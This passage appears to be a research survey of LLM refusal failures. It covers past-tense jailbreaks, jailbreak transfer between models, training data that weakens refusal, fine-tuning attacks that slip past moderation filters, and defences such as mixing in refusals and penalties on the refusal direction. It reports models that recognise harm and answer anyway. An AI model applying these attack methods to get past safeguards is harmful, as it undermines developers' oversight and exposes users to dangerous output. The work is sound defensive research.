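But the evidence is thin. It comes from only five conversations, and the probe was run on the answers, not the requests, so it can't show what the model represented before it started writing. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the result. All five had succeeded against the version with circuit breakers, and an attack is more likely to get past that defence if the model's internal states look benign, so the sample would tend to exclude attacks that leave the harm visible in those states.

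*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) shows that phrasing can affect refusal even when the request is explicit. The model it tested refused some statements when they were asserted directly, but not when they were put as a question and then affirmed. Restoring the internal difference between the two versions brought refusal back in 12 of 13 cases. The difference covered the last 21 tokens of the prompt, so it could include harmfulness, refusal or both.

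### Two causes in the training

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might insist that the film assistant start every answer with "Certainly", which makes a refusal awkward.

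The second reason is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than capability training. A model learns from pretraining to understand rare languages, codes and roundabout phrasing. The examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer and mostly use plain wording, so it may understand a harmful request but not refuse it, because the request resembles none of those examples.

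Implicit references fit the second cause well. Chen and colleagues blame safety training that pairs openly harmful requests with refusals but leaves out the social knowledge needed to recognise veiled ones. They did not test whether adding that knowledge would help. Competing objectives could also contribute, because an attack that hides its subject inside a harmless task gives the model a legitimate instruction to follow.

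These causes leave open whether the model recognises the harm. Ball and colleagues suggest that, because of mismatched generalisation, a model could recognise harm but not refuse. That would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training mainly strengthens the model's tendency to refuse. But unfamiliar wording could also make the model worse at recognising harm.

### Putting a request in the past tense

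In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran the cleanest test of mismatched generalisation by rewriting harmful requests as questions about the past. A harmless equivalent would be changing "How do I make pancakes?" to "How did people make pancakes?" The new question still names its subject, so the model has no implicit reference to infer. If refusal depended on meaning alone, such a small change should make little difference.

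GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any of the rewrites succeeded. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for seven of the ten models, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
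| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

Repetition accounts for only part of the rise. For GPT-4o, the past tense already worked on 57% of requests at the first attempt.

The future tense worked less well on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. (Their appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the future-tense heading, presumably by mistake, so it is unclear exactly how they produced the future versions.)

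They then tried to close the gap by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with varying amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on the other 50 requests. In the next table, all figures are percentages, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that the model declined.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
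|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The 2% mix is the best evidence for mismatched generalisation, because attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only 3 points. After training on a few examples, the model also refused past-tense requests it had not seen in training. The 5% mix removed the remaining successes, but some of that gain may have come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer in general.

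### Later models and models that reason

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the attack on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found success rates of 28% to 51%. The rate for Gemma-2 9B was 74% in the first study and 38% in this one. Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4, which may explain much of the difference, although other settings could have contributed.

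Extra training also worked less well in their experiments. Training on a mix with 5% refusals of past-tense requests lowered attack success from 42% to 21% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 51% to 47% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound risky from 12.9% to 38.8%. With 30% refusals in the mix, attack success on Qwen fell to zero, but the model refused 98.5% of those harmless prompts. The new examples therefore did more to make Qwen refuse in general than to teach it to ignore tense.

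Park and colleagues also looked for the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) involved in successful past-tense attacks. Switching these heads off lowered success by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on some of the heads distinguished past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model still detects the harm, but that the tense signal prevents refusal. This remains a conjecture because their probes measured tense, not harmfulness.

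The written reasoning of some models supports the second explanation more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the reasoning summaries for successful attacks on OpenAI's o1 models. In these summaries, the models acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but they often answered anyway because it was about history. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes a similar failure, "benign reframing", in which a reasoning model identifies a risk and then assumes that the user has an innocent purpose. However, written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines a model's answer.

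*PAST2HARM* (2026) tested a newer version of the past-tense attack on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Having a language model rewrite the request worked much better than changing the verbs by a fixed rule, so presenting the request as a historical question probably matters more than the verb form. The attack succeeded on only 26% of requests to GPT-Image-2 within two attempts. These retests cover small open models and multimodal ones, so they don't show how well the attack would work on the leading text models of 2026.

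### Legitimate questions about the past

Many questions about the past deserve an answer. If a historian asks how forgers or smugglers worked, a model that replies in general terms has not failed. Rewriting a request can also change its meaning. If "Write a birthday card" becomes "How did people congratulate each other on birthdays?", a good answer describes customs rather than providing a card. A judge that counts this answer as fulfilling the original request overstates the attack's success.

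The judges in the past-tense study disagreed considerably. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 88% according to GPT-4 but 65% according to a Llama-3 judge instructed to require specific harmful details. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 53% and 25%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that some successful answers from the o1 models were of limited use, such as general advice on writing an article when the request was for the article itself. The low success rates for direct requests are not evidence that the judges are reliable on such answers, because direct requests mostly produced refusals, which are easy to score.

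Even so, the 65% rate under the stricter judge is far above the 1% for direct requests. An interest in history also can't explain the future-tense results, where GPT-4o's rate was 47% under the same judge. And a policy of answering historical questions may justify an account of how forgers operated, but it doesn't justify working instructions, which are just as usable whatever the tense of the question.

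The differences between subjects are consistent with a mix of real failures and lenient scoring. The attack worked best on hacking, fraud and economic harm, where a detailed account of what people did may contain the method. It worked less well on harassment and disinformation, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to more conspicuous wording. Another possible reason is that requests in those categories often ask for a finished text, which a description of the past does not supply. Human raters could distinguish real failures from lenient scoring by checking whether each answer gives more practical help than an ordinary history book would.

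## How far the attacks transfer between models

An attack that works on one chat model may also work on others. This matters most for closed models, because an attacker can develop the attack on an open model and only then try it on the closed one.

Suppose two companies each train a model to refuse pancake recipes. A prompt transfers if the same text gets a recipe from both models. A training set transfers if fine-tuning on it weakens refusal in both. A conversation transfers if a user can start it on one model, continue it on the other with the earlier replies included, and get the recipe there. Evidence about prompts is weak evidence about training sets or conversations, because fine-tuning changes the second model, and a continued conversation contains replies that the second model might never have written itself.

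### Prompts that work on two models

Angell and colleagues studied prompt transfer among 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques, including role-play, encodings and persuasion, to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of them. If eight answers score 0 and two score 0.9, the prompt's strength is 0.18 and its success is 0.9. The difference matters because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

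The researchers then tested how well a prompt's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model, counting a score above 0.5 as success. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. They report 380 pairs of models, which counts each pair in both directions. They averaged the two directions, so there are 190 distinct results.

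The AUROC can be high even when few prompts transfer. If the target complies with only 2% of the prompts, but these are the strongest 2% on the source, the AUROC is 1.

#### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues expected prompts to transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. The vectors of two models can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and their coordinates have no shared meaning. Instead, the researchers compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran every model on the same 10,000 harmless Alpaca prompts and recorded the vector at the chat template's last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the nearest vectors. The similarity of two models is

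m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

where G is the set of all links from a prompt to one of its neighbours in one model, and G′ is the same set in the other.

A toy example with five prompts and one neighbour each shows how this works.

| Prompt about | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Nearest in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | waffles | waffles | birthday card |
| Waffles | pancakes | pancakes | pancakes |
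| Bicycle | flat tyre | flat tyre | flat tyre |
| Flat tyre | bicycle | bicycle | waffles |
| Birthday card | pancakes | bicycle | pancakes |

Models A and B share four of their six distinct links, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Models A and C share three of seven, so theirs is 0.43.

The similarity score m is generally lower than the fraction of neighbours that two models share. If they share a fraction s, m is s/(2 − s), so a score of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their neighbours. With 100 neighbours out of 10,000 prompts, two unrelated models would score about 0.005.

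Pairs of very similar models always had a high AUROC, while AUROC varied widely among dissimilar pairs. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose more steadily with similarity. But only six models were that large, and three of them were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models from one family also tend to share training data and methods, possibly including their safety training, so similarity might simply reflect a common origin. The researchers also chose to measure similarity at four fifths of the models' depth because that depth predicted transfer best, so the relation may look stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance.

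### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity itself helps prompts transfer between models, Angell and colleagues increased it by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers never asked the teacher a harmful question. Because training on harmless data can weaken refusal, they also trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals.

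They did this with three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the share of common neighbours rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within one family barely changed similarity, perhaps because related models have already learned from much the same data.

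The researchers then took the prompts that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose during training in all three pairs, whether they set the threshold for a strong prompt at 0.5 or as high as 0.9. They also optimised new prompts against each student before and after distillation, and the prompts optimised after distillation transferred better.

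The teacher did not change during distillation, so each of the original prompts worked on it as well as before. Distillation changed which prompts worked well on the student. Suppose three out of ten prompts get a pancake recipe from the teacher. Before distillation, four of the ten work well on the student, and one of those four also works on the teacher. Afterwards, a different set of four works well on the student, and three of those also work on the teacher. Training the student to imitate the teacher's harmless answers has made success on the student a better predictor of success on the teacher.

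The added refusals may have contributed to the improvement, along with the student's greater similarity to the target. They could have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only the most effective prompts passed the threshold. Those prompts would probably work better on any model. Training a student on a third model's answers, with the same refusals added, would show how much of the improvement depends on imitating the target.

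Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely gaps in safety training. Their best argument is that the student came to share more of the teacher's vulnerabilities even though it never saw, and so could not have copied, the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks. However, harmless answers can pass on other things, such as habits in how an answer begins, and the opening has a large effect on whether a model refuses. The conclusion is also compatible with Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's idea of mismatched generalisation, because similar safety training may leave gaps in the same places if two models represent text alike.

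Similarity and transfer did not rise at the same pace during distillation either. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They used only single messages, so their results do not cover requests that refer to earlier parts of a conversation.

### Screening prompts with a small model

Transfer can also help a defender. A safety filter that reads only the prompt is fast but misses many disguised requests. One that also reads the answer has more information but must wait for a large model to write it. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) had a very small model write rough answers first, assuming that a jailbreak made for a large model will often affect a small one too.

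In the main tests, the small model wrote 20 drafts for each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a safety filter with 8 billion parameters, then labelled each draft as safe or unsafe, and the system blocked the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts counted as unsafe. Refusals by the small model also counted as a warning sign. Prompts that were not blocked went to the large model. The user never saw the drafts.

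Cai and colleagues used draft models with 125 and 135 million parameters to protect three models with 14 to 72 billion. With the smaller draft model, the system reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for prompts with optimised strings of characters and 7.7% for an attack that produces more natural text.

The average reduction was 17.4% compared with the same filter reading the large model's actual answer. The standard deviation was 44.7%, so the system probably missed more attacks than that filter in some cases. Its clearest advantage was speed. It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the slowest model's full answer could take over five minutes.

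Cai and colleagues argue that even one unsafe draft in 20 is a sign of an attack, because ordinary prompts almost never produce any. But the system's 15% threshold requires at least four. If a prompt produces an unsafe draft 10% of the time, independently each time, it has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 drafts but only a 13% chance of producing at least four. A lower threshold would catch more of these prompts but might block more harmless ones. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, as did Llama Guard 2 alone. These were general questions about writing, reasoning and knowledge, so the result does not show how the system would treat harmless questions that sound dangerous.

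The system's success is also weaker evidence of jailbreak transfer than it appears. The smaller draft model, OPT-125M, is a base model with no refusal training, so an unsafe draft shows that the prompt tends to lead to harmful text, but not that it overcame a refusal. This doesn't matter for filtering, which only requires the harmful content to become visible.

The filter might miss implicit references, because the small model has to work out what the user means before it can write an unsafe draft. When Wu and colleagues tested their attack on Qwen-2-0.5B, which has four times as many parameters as OPT-125M, the model often seemed to fail at the task without refusing. A draft model that misses the reference would write something harmless, and the filter would let the prompt through to a model that understands it.

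### Training data chosen on another model

Some methods use a model's gradients to find the harmless examples that do the most damage when the model is trained on them. Computing these gradients requires access to the model's weights and, if the model is large, a lot of computation. An attacker could avoid both problems by selecting examples with a small open model and then training a different model on them.

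Guan and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to select 100 outlier examples, then trained six other models on them: Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. All six became more harmful than they were before training.

To test whether the selection transferred, it is more useful to compare selected examples with random ones. A comparison with the untrained model doesn't show transfer, because random examples can also weaken refusal, as they did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. For Qwen2 7B, Guan and colleagues report average harmfulness of 3.22 on the 5-point scale after training on selected examples and 1.63 after training on random ones. It is unclear whether they used Llama 2 or Qwen2 itself to select the examples.

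Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that selected examples can lose much of their effect on other models. They trained three newer models on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. The selected examples raised average harmfulness by at most 0.55 points more than ordinary Alpaca data did, and in one of the nine comparisons harmfulness was slightly lower. If these were examples He and colleagues originally selected with Llama 2, they transferred poorly. The training method may also have weakened the effect, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA and He and colleagues originally used full training.

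Wang and colleagues built a separate version of their own dataset, SafeOff, for each of the three models, and it weakened refusal in all of them. This shows that the method of construction transfers, but not that a single training set does. On their account, a version made for one model should work on another only if that model also tends to refuse the rewritten instructions. Researchers could check this by measuring the second model's refusals before training it.

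#### Ordinary datasets on different models

The same dataset can affect models differently, even when its examples have not been specially selected. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, Alpaca weakened refusal in every model, but the maths problems in GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B. This happened with all three random seeds, so an unlucky seed is not a good explanation.

Training on the maths problems changed OLMo-2-13B internally in much the same way as training on instruction data changed other models. Afterwards, a frozen probe at the chat template's last token separated harmful from harmless requests by only 0.20 to 0.23 times as much as before, a smaller fraction than in any other LoRA run.

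It is not clear what makes OLMo-2-13B different. The models came from several developers and had different kinds of post-training, and Cao and colleagues did not test these differences separately. A developer who has used a dataset safely with one model should therefore test refusal again before using it with another, even if the data are as harmless as school-level maths.

### Conversations continued on another model

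The implicit-reference attack by Wu and colleagues ends with a follow-up message asking the model for more detail about a text it has just written. In a cross-model version, GPT-4o wrote the text, and a different model received the conversation and answered the follow-up. The researchers reasoned that a model might refuse the opening request but still expand an existing text.

Wu and colleagues tried this on two models that had been relatively resistant to the original attack, using the same 100 harmful requests and up to 20 attempts at each. The success rate rose from 77% to 81% for Llama-3-8B and from 67% to 71% for Qwen-2-1.5B. They present these gains as evidence that the attack transfers between models.

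With only 100 requests, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Treating the two conditions as separate samples, the standard error of the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where n is the number of requests in each condition. For Llama-3-8B, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/100 + 0.81 × 0.19/100), or about 5.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15. For Qwen-2-1.5B, the standard error is 6.5 points and the interval runs from −9 to 17. With rates like those for Llama-3-8B, it would take about 800 requests in each condition before a 4-point gain excluded zero.

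A paired test could be more sensitive, because both conditions used the same requests. It uses only the requests whose outcome changed between conditions. If GPT-4o's text made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change to success or to failure. A net gain of four could mean that four requests changed to success and none to failure. The probability of all four changing in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. If ten changed to success and six to failure, the net gain would be the same, but the probability of a difference at least that large by chance would be about 45%.

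So even the most favourable outcome would not reach the usual 5% threshold for either model alone. The two models combined might reach it. If all eight changes were from failure to success, and assuming the changes are independent, the probability would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. Checking this would require the outcome of each request in both conditions, but Wu and colleagues' table gives only the overall rates.

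Even if the gain is real, it may not come from weaker refusal. Few of Qwen-2-1.5B's answers in the original attack contained a refusal phrase, so most of its failures were probably due to limited ability, which a well-written opening text from GPT-4o could have helped with. Llama-3-8B is a better test because it refused more often. Comparing refusals with and without GPT-4o's text, on the first attempt and with many more requests, would show more clearly whether a model is less likely to refuse a conversation that began on another model.

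## Keeping refusal intact through fine-tuning

A developer can try to preserve a model's refusals before fine-tuning, during it, by testing and repairing the finished model, or while the model is in use. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty published methods. They point out that researchers typically test their method on their own fine-tuned model, using their own judge and choice of competing methods. An attack success rate of 5% in one paper and 15% in another therefore doesn't show which defence is better. The most useful comparisons come from experiments that tried several methods on the same model.

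### Before training

Running training data through a content filter works against openly harmful data. When Kazdan and colleagues tried such a dataset, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 90% of it and OpenAI blocked the training. But the filter flagged none of a dataset that included harmful text in a cipher. It also flags some ordinary data, so a vendor has to tolerate some flagged examples.

A stricter filter would not help with benign data, which contain nothing harmful to find. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) used the same safety classifier to screen their training data and to judge the model afterwards. They started with 600 everyday instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, and removed the 26 items that the classifier flagged or labelled as refusals. After they trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual chat model, on the rest, the share of its Korean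 answers to harmful requests that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%.

A vendor could instead check how likely the original model is to refuse the requests in a dataset. Counting refusals would miss about two thirds of the instructions in SafeOff. For those, however, Wang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of one stock refusal was −8.4, compared with −24.5 for the original wording. The refusal is thus about ten million times as likely, although its probability is still only about 2 in 10,000. A screen based on this signal might catch SafeOff, but it would also catch honest attempts to reduce over-refusal. It would probably miss datasets like Alpaca, whose requests rarely raise the probability of a refusal.

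Developers can also give a model extra safety training before anyone fine-tunes it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, which made it much more robust to fine-tuning on summaries. The training slightly lowered the model's general answer quality, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5% in their test.

Results from Guo and colleagues are less encouraging. They gave two copies of each model extra refusal training, and both copies had an attack success rate of 0% before LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows the rates, in per cent, after that training.

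| Extra safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 9.1 |
| 256 | 58.8 | 21.2 |
| About 10,000 | 31.2 | 16.7 |

In three of the four comparisons, the model with extra training ended up less safe than the one without it. These are averages over two runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, a perfect score before fine-tuning does not guarantee a good one afterwards.

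### Mixing refusals into the training data

The simplest defence during training is to add some harmful requests with refusals to the customer's data. A few hundred were enough in early experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. Even adding 2,000 changed the model's scores on three standard benchmarks by no more than 0.4 points compared with training without safety examples. However, the model trained with 2,000 examples over-refused, rejecting more than half of 50 harmless test prompts. Safety examples phrased as questions also protected less well against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions did.

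Bianchi and colleagues started from LLaMA, which had no refusal training. Their results show that a model can learn refusals alongside other tasks, but don't directly show that it can keep refusals it already has.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested the second case. They collected 47 refusals that Tiny Aya had written itself and added them to the 1,800 training examples, either once or in five copies. For comparison, they used the same refusals in SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the customer's examples and a the gradient of the loss on the refusals. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps with the task makes the refusals less likely. SafeGrad then replaces g with

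g′ = g − (⟨g, a⟩ / ⟨a, a⟩) a,

which removes the conflicting part. Suppose that in a pancake model with two weights, g is (3, −1) and a is (−1, 3). Their inner product is −6 and ⟨a, a⟩ is 10, so g′ is (2.4, 0.8). Its inner product with a is zero, so a small step along it leaves the refusals about as likely as before.

The next table gives averages over three runs. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is the training time on a laptop.

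| Training | Harmful requests, Korean: flagged | Harmless requests, Korean: refused | Harmless requests, English: refused | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.6 | – |
| Ordinary | 17.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 78 |
| SafeGrad | 9.5 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 88 |
| Refusals added once | 8.7 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 79 |
| Refusals added five times | 7.1 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 82 |

SafeGrad prevented about two thirds of the rise in flagged Korean answers without making the model refuse more harmless requests than it originally did. Five copies of the refusals prevented more of the rise and took less time, but increased over-refusal in English by half. All the trained models scored slightly lower than the original on a general test of answer quality, and neither defence noticeably lowered the scores further.

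The comparison may overstate how well mixing works, because the added refusals answered requests from the same collection as the test requests. Nikkumbh and colleagues also warn that their classifier may respond to explicit refusal wording, which mixing teaches directly, and nobody read the repaired models' answers.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data seems to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests better than refusal of disguised ones. Du and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples to about 16,700 reasoning problems and dialogues, and trained Llama 2 on the mix. On plain requests from AdvBench, average harmfulness on a 5-point scale was 2.02 after training without the safety examples and 1.12 with them, close to the original model's 1.03. On one set of jailbreak prompts, average harmfulness was 4.29 without the safety examples and 4.46 with them. A developer who tests only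 plain requests could wrongly conclude that mixing had solved the problem.

### Restricting the update

Guo and colleagues tried two restricted kinds of training, LoRA and sharpness-aware training. In Llama-3.1-8B, only LoRA preserved refusal, and only with the smaller dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, sharpness-aware training with 100 examples reduced attack success to 32.7%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary training. With 5,000 examples it no longer helped, and attack success was 60.3%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training.

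Other methods single out the parts of the model that matter for safety. Safe LoRA trains the model normally, then projects the finished update onto a part of weight space associated with the model's original safety training. Another method freezes the layers that seem most important for safety. Du and colleagues tried both on Llama 2, using their mix of reasoning problems and dialogue. They measured attack success with a phrase list and averaged it over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The table shows this average and the accuracy on the reasoning problems, both in per cent.

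| Training | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 42.6 | 57.2 |
| Safety layers frozen | 47.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 safety examples added | 35.3 | 66.8 |

Safe LoRA erased over a third of the model's gain on the task, and freezing layers erased about a quarter. Both left the model far less safe than before training. Adding safety examples worked better, without reducing the gain. On maths problems, Safe LoRA had a lower attack success rate than added safety examples (33.6% compared with 40.6%), but it again erased about a third of the gain.

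### Holding the refusal direction in place

Du and colleagues' own defence penalises movement along the original refusal direction. A strong penalty throughout training held back learning, so they tried two other versions, one with a mild penalty throughout and one with a strong penalty only in a warm-up phase before ordinary training. They compared these with SWAT, a different warm-up method that shifts more of the early learning to parts of the network where changes do less harm to safety. The table shows attack success in per cent, measured as before.

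| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty at first | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| SWAT | 27.8 | 31.4 | 55.9 |
| SWAT and safety examples | 24.8 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Strong penalty at first and safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

Combining the early penalty with 1,000 safety examples gave the lowest rate in every model. Task accuracy stayed within about a point of that from ordinary training. The warm-up makes training longer, though, and its best length differs between models.

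The refusal direction's share of the protection is less clear. The early penalty alone did worse than SWAT on Llama 3, and the two methods differed by only two points there once both included safety examples. Du and colleagues tested safety examples as the only defence on Llama 2 but not on the two newer models, where the examples may account for much of the protection. The main experiments also measured harm and reasoning but not over-refusal, the usual side effect of adding refusals.

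*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a later method that also tries to preserve the internal features behind refusal. The main test used models trained on ten harmful examples, so the results provide little evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Protecting the first tokens

If refusal depends mostly on how an answer begins, training could be allowed to change later tokens freely and the opening only a little. Qi and colleagues do this by scaling the training signal for each token in a target answer by

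w = 2σ(β[log p₀ − log p]),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives the token, p is the probability that the model in training gives it, and σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, p equals p₀ and w is 1, as in ordinary training. As the token becomes more likely, w falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 2.7 times as likely as it was, w is about 0.24 if it is the third token of the answer and 0.95 if it is the thirtieth.

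The constraint lowered Llama 2's task performance by 1.6 points on the dialogue summaries and 0.6 points on the database queries, where a warm-up alone had preserved its refusals nearly as well. The reduction was larger on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7% with ordinary training but only to 37.4% with the constraint, about a quarter less improvement. Attack success after ordinary training on GSM8K was only 3.3%, so there was little for the constraint to prevent. The constraint lowered Gemma's task performance by almost nothing, but ordinary training on these datasets had hardly weakened Gemma's refusals.

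A follow-up, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), chooses which tokens to constrain during fine-tuning by their role in safety instead of their position. It picks the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained model and its base model on harmful questions.

### Letting the original model begin

A vendor can also change how the model answers without changing the training. Kazdan and colleagues had a copy of the original model write the first 15 tokens of every answer, usually about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model continued from there. When the original model opened with a refusal, the fine-tuned model usually kept refusing.

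This defence worked well against two kinds of harmless training data that make a model more willing to agree: the obedient-character data and data in which every answer starts with a cheerful acceptance. In Llama and Gemma models, attack success fell from 37–73% to 10–17%. The defence helped much less against data that teach a model to refuse and then answer anyway. Models trained on such data normally start a harmful answer with a refusal, and attack success against them was 35–66% without the defence and 29–60% with it.

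Filtering the finished answers was not a reliable alternative. When Llama Guard 3 checked the whole answer, 31% to 47% of attacks using refuse-then-answer data still succeeded. Kazdan and colleagues think the refusal at the start caused the filter to misclassify these answers.

The vendor also has to run two models. Because the original model controls the opening of each response, it could interfere with legitimate training. For example, a customer who has trained a model to return only a database query might get a polite introductory sentence first.

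### Testing and repairing the finished model

None of the defences measured so far makes it unnecessary to test the fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues propose that developers report a frozen probe's reading alongside the refusal rate of every fine-tuned model. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or still distinguishes them but no longer acts on the distinction, and these faults would need different repairs.

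The test takes only one pass through the model per request, with no answer to generate and no judge. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, those with less separation left at the template's last token had generally lost more of their tendency to refuse, with rank correlations from −0.93 to −0.69. A developer with a dozen versions from different random seeds could use this measurement to discard the worst ones before running slower tests.

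It can't replace those tests. No single pass mark works for every model, because readings from different models aren't comparable. The evidence also comes only from ordinary English datasets. A model trained to refuse first and then answer might well pass, because the reading is taken just before the response begins and measures whether the model is likely to refuse.

Testing refusal only in English can also miss the damage. The share of Tiny Aya's answers that were flagged rose by less than one percentage point in English, too little to distinguish from chance, but more than tripled in Korean. The Korean rate rose just as much when Nikkumbh and colleagues left all Korean examples out of the training data. The rate also rose by 11.7 points in Thai and 8.1 in Vietnamese, neither of which was in the training data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins,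 Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in experiments with nine languages. Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in another language, but the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

Unreliable judges are also a problem when testing in more languages. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from Tiny Aya without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but the increase they found was about 40% to 75% of the increase the classifier had measured. One of the researchers, reading separate samples, had found no clear increase. On harmless prompts, the classifier also flagged the fine-tuned model's Korean answers 5.5 percentage points more often than the original model's, so it may have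 partly reacted to a change in style. Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore advise developers to test every language a model will serve, run the same classifier on harmless prompts, and have a native speaker read a sample blind.

If a test shows that refusals have weakened, a few dozen safety examples may restore them, although one of the models Guo and colleagues recovered lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Seth and colleagues describe a quicker repair that edits the model's weights with simple arithmetic in seconds, but it requires the weights of both a safety-trained reference model and its base model.

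### Who can use these defences

Customers of a closed fine-tuning service can add refusals to their data and test the resulting model's answers. They can't read internal states, keep an internal direction fixed or choose a different training objective, because they don't have access to the weights. Only the vendor can use those defences, and it has to expect that some customers will try to get around them. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, concludes that current defences of such services are ineffective because attackers can introduce harmful behaviour with harmless-looking data.

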